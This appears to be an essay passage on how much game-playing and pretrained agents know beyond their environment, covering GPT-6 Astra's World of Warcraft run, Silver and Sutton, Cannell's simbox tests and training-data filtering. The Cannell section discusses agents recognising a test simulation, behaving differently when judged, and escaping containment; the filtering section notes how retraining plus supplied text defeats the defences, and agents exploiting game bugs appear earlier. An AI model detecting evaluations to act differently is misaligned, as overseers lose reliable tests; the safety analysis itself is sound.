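Suppose a real door opens with a random four-digit code. An agent trained in a game that has nothing to do with the door has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, however long it plays. If the designer carelessly reused the code for a chest in the game, the agent can find it by trying combinations. A language model could know the code before it starts playing if someone posted it on a forum.

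The chest also shows a weakness in the list. The limit depends on what the environment actually contains, and designers may not remember or notice everything they put in it.

### Facts, skills and discoveries

The limit applies to facts about the outside world but hardly at all to skill. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and every good strategy follows from them, so an agent can become far better than its designer without receiving any more information. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It discovered strategies that its designers had not known when they supplied the rules, and these strategies changed how people play both games.

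An agent trained only in a game can also learn to exploit the game's errors. Nobody had listed the Q*bert bug, but it was in the game's program, so the agent that exploited it still learned only from the game. A designer can be confident that such an agent knows nothing about France, but can't predict what it will learn to do.

### When recalled knowledge matters

Pretrained agents know things their environment has not shown them. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote about Oak's Parcel before the game had introduced it. If the experimenter had ended the game after the first town, the model would still have known about the parcel.

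Whether an agent's outside knowledge matters depends on why the designer wants to limit it. If the designer wants to predict how well the agent will play, knowledge it can't use makes little difference. Agents that remembered the official Pokémon games still got lost in fan-made ones, and Gemini misused Full Heal although it could explain what the item does. A designer can therefore regain some control by changing a game's map or rules.

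If an environment depends on the agent not knowing a fact, the agent's failure to use that fact is poor protection. The failure may be due to the harness, as some of the models' failures in NetHack were, and an agent with a better harness or a newer model may use the fact.

### World of Warcraft without the screen

GPT-6 Astra played through the orc starting zone of World of Warcraft in October 2026. Besides facts about the game, the run involved agent-wow, the open-source program the model used to play, and AzerothCore, the private server's software, which reproduces a 2010 version of the game.

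克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, reports that agent-wow does not fight, find paths or accept quests for the model. It only lets the model add modules of its own. The developer started the run with a single prompt, and Astra built the rest:

| | Supplied by the software | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Raw messages from the server | A selection of 28 message types, and a Python script that turned them into a constantly updated model of the surroundings |
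| Quests | Database files with each quest's requirements, order and locations | Reading the files and planning from them |
| Movement | A map of the ground on which characters can walk | A C++ program that worked out routes with an existing path-finding library |
| Tactics | Nothing in the prompt | Selling junk, switching to better weapons, learning new skills before the last cave |

The database served as a guide, and the developer compared reading it to spending hours on Wowhead, a website where players look up quests. The run is therefore weak evidence that Astra recalled the quests.

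Astra's programming ability clearly came from training. An agent that started from random behaviour would have had to discover Python, C++ and the format of the server's messages by trial and error, with no sign of success until a working program moved the character. Astra is unusually good at this kind of work. Willison reports that it scored 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7%.

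But some of this apparent skill may be recall. *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* (林, 2026) treats the run as evidence that Astra can interpret undocumented network protocols. AzerothCore's source code is public, however, so the model may have seen the message formats during pretraining. A protocol invented for the test would be better evidence.

It is equally hard to tell where the tactics came from. Before entering the last cave, Astra visited a trainer to learn new skills and accepted both of the cave's quests so it could complete them in one trip. The prompt didn't mention these tactics, so 克雷西 believes Astra worked them out from the quest data and the characters' positions. But experienced players use the same tactics, and the model could have learned them from two decades of guides.

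In a few places, the server's map of walkable ground wrongly includes paths through walls, and Astra followed them. The developer described this as exploiting a bug. It didn't require any memory of the game, because any program that followed the computed routes would have done the same.

The path-finder is the most instructive part of the run for a designer. Agent-wow did not include one, but Astra could still find paths because it could write its own program from the available files. A list of what an environment supplies is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled programmer can do there.

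An experimenter could test how much Astra relied on memory by rewriting only the quests in the game's database. An agent that worked from the files would do as well as before, while one that relied on memory would look for the old quests. Testing it in a harder part of the game would also be more informative, since the enemies in the starting zone are weak. The developer plans to test whether one agent can get from level 1 to level 80, and whether a team can clear Icecrown Citadel, a dungeon for 25 players.

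### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that human knowledge can hold an agent back. In their view, imitating people can make an agent competent at many things, but new theorems and technologies lie beyond what anyone has written. An agent may also inherit people's mistakes if it never checks its ideas against the world, so one trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits.

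They expect the strongest abilities to come from agents that learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years. The rewards would measure results instead of a person's opinion of the agent's plan. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep. They cite AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, as an early example of learning from experience. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through practice. Silver has since left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

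This kind of training would not give designers back their control over what an agent knows. Silver and Sutton want agents to act in the real world, using computers, instruments and conversations with people, and nobody can list in advance what such an agent will observe. They point out that experience can include human data, just as a dog learns entirely from experience that includes people. An agent that explored the web could come across a walkthrough and learn from it.

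They also accept that these agents could be riskier in some ways. People would have fewer chances to step in while an agent pursued a long-term goal, and an agent that thought less like a person could be harder to interpret. But they argue that an agent that keeps learning could notice its behaviour worries people and change it.

The main objection comes from the field's history, which Silver and Sutton recount. Agents trained in simulations mastered many games with clear rules and rewards, but that success did not carry over to open-ended problems. Language models trained on human text could handle a far wider range of tasks. Even AlphaProof needed human proofs to get started. Silver and Sutton reply that the next agents will combine the breadth that came from human data with AlphaZero's ability to discover things.

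Astra's results in unfamiliar games fit this combination. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it developed itself. Astra learned the rules by playing, but it already knew how to reason with logic and write notation. The result supports Silver and Sutton's view that agents can learn what no guide contains, but not the stronger idea that human text will become unimportant, because that text probably helped Astra learn so quickly.

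### Cannell: a world without the internet

Jacob Cannell wants to use the limit on an agent's knowledge as a safety measure. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he proposed testing designs for human-level AI in closed simulations, which he calls simboxes. Developers would study whether agents that grew up inside them came to care about one another.

The simulated worlds would have magic in place of most technology, so that the agents would lack even the concept of a computer. They would not know that anyone was watching. In one possible final test, an agent that had gained great power would have to choose between giving its life to bring all the others back and keeping its power at their expense.

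An agent that had read much of the internet would ruin a test run in a simulation, because it might recognise the simulation and change its behaviour. It would also be harder to contain. Cannell argues that even a brilliant mind is limited by its training data, and that Einstein, raised in a village in 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent could infer what the outside world is like from clues in the simulation. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, since any world that people design contains some information about them. Cannell replies that the inference would take about as much computing power as a whole civilisation has, that the developers would notice this use, and that a careful design would leave few clues. He also expects human-level agents to come long before any that could attempt this.

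His reply is reasonable for detailed facts about the outside world, but an agent might suspect that it is being judged even if it knows none of them. Cannell notes that people who knew nothing of computers have repeatedly come to believe in gods who reward or punish them after death. An agent with such a belief would have a selfish reason to behave well, and its behaviour would look like altruism. He thinks preventing these beliefs is harder than preventing escape.

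A more practical objection is that developers would not release the same agent they tested. In Cannell's plan, they would use the simulations to choose a design, then train a final agent outside them. That agent would have the knowledge that the simulations withheld, and it might behave differently as a result. Cannell answers that the simulations test the design, not the individual agent, and that many tests at different scales would help predict how the design behaves in the real world. Nobody yet knows how reliable such predictions would be. In Minecraft, at least, first training an agent to imitate videos greatly changed what it then learned from the same kind of training.

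In the simplest simbox he suggests, a text adventure run by a language model, that model could mention things the agents are not supposed to know. The agents may never have been trained on internet text, but the model that describes their world has. To prevent leaks, the developers would have to check its descriptions or use a model that lacks the knowledge.

### Filtering the training text

Developers can try to produce such a model by removing a topic from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with a relatively harmless set of biology questions. A language model first compiled a list of key terms from relevant papers. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. The stricter version of the filter removed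 all flagged documents, while in the other version a small classifier put some harmless ones back during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their other abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining.

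Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the quiz, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Quizzes about games can also overstate a model's knowledge if their answer choices give away the correct one.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical knowledge out of the training data for models of different sizes and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest, it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is small, but the trend across model sizes suggests that a larger one may not learn more from the traces that a filter misses.

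The main objection to filtering is that a model can get the information elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it successfully. Similarly, even if Astra had never read about a World of Warcraft quest, it could have looked the quest up in the database.

O'Brien and colleagues respond that developers should combine filtering with other defences. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic. It made models much worse at using the passage. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model further on the topic and gave it the passage.

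The weakness can even be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers, because the company can supply the missing knowledge only to trusted users. In the inequality, a perfect filter removes *W* from the training text *D*, so the agent can learn about *W* only from its environment. The environment's designer then decides whether the agent gets that fact, much as with an agent trained from scratch.

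O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data is effective for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. By that reasoning, the location of a key in Pokémon would be easier to remove than programming knowledge, which appears throughout the training text and without which the model would be much less useful. A model trained without any World of Warcraft guides would still be able to write its own path-finding program.

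Adding false information is not a good substitute. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately incorrect biology texts, which often raised their scores on the real questions, perhaps because the texts familiarized them with the subject. Planting false walkthroughs might likewise teach a model more about a game than its developers intended.

Researchers could also use filtering to measure how much recall contributes to play. They could train two models on the same text, with everything about Pokémon removed for one of them, and have both play Pokémon Red with the same harness. Unlike a comparison with a fan-made game, this would keep the map, puzzles and graphics identical. The experiment would be expensive because both models would have to be good enough to make progress in the game.
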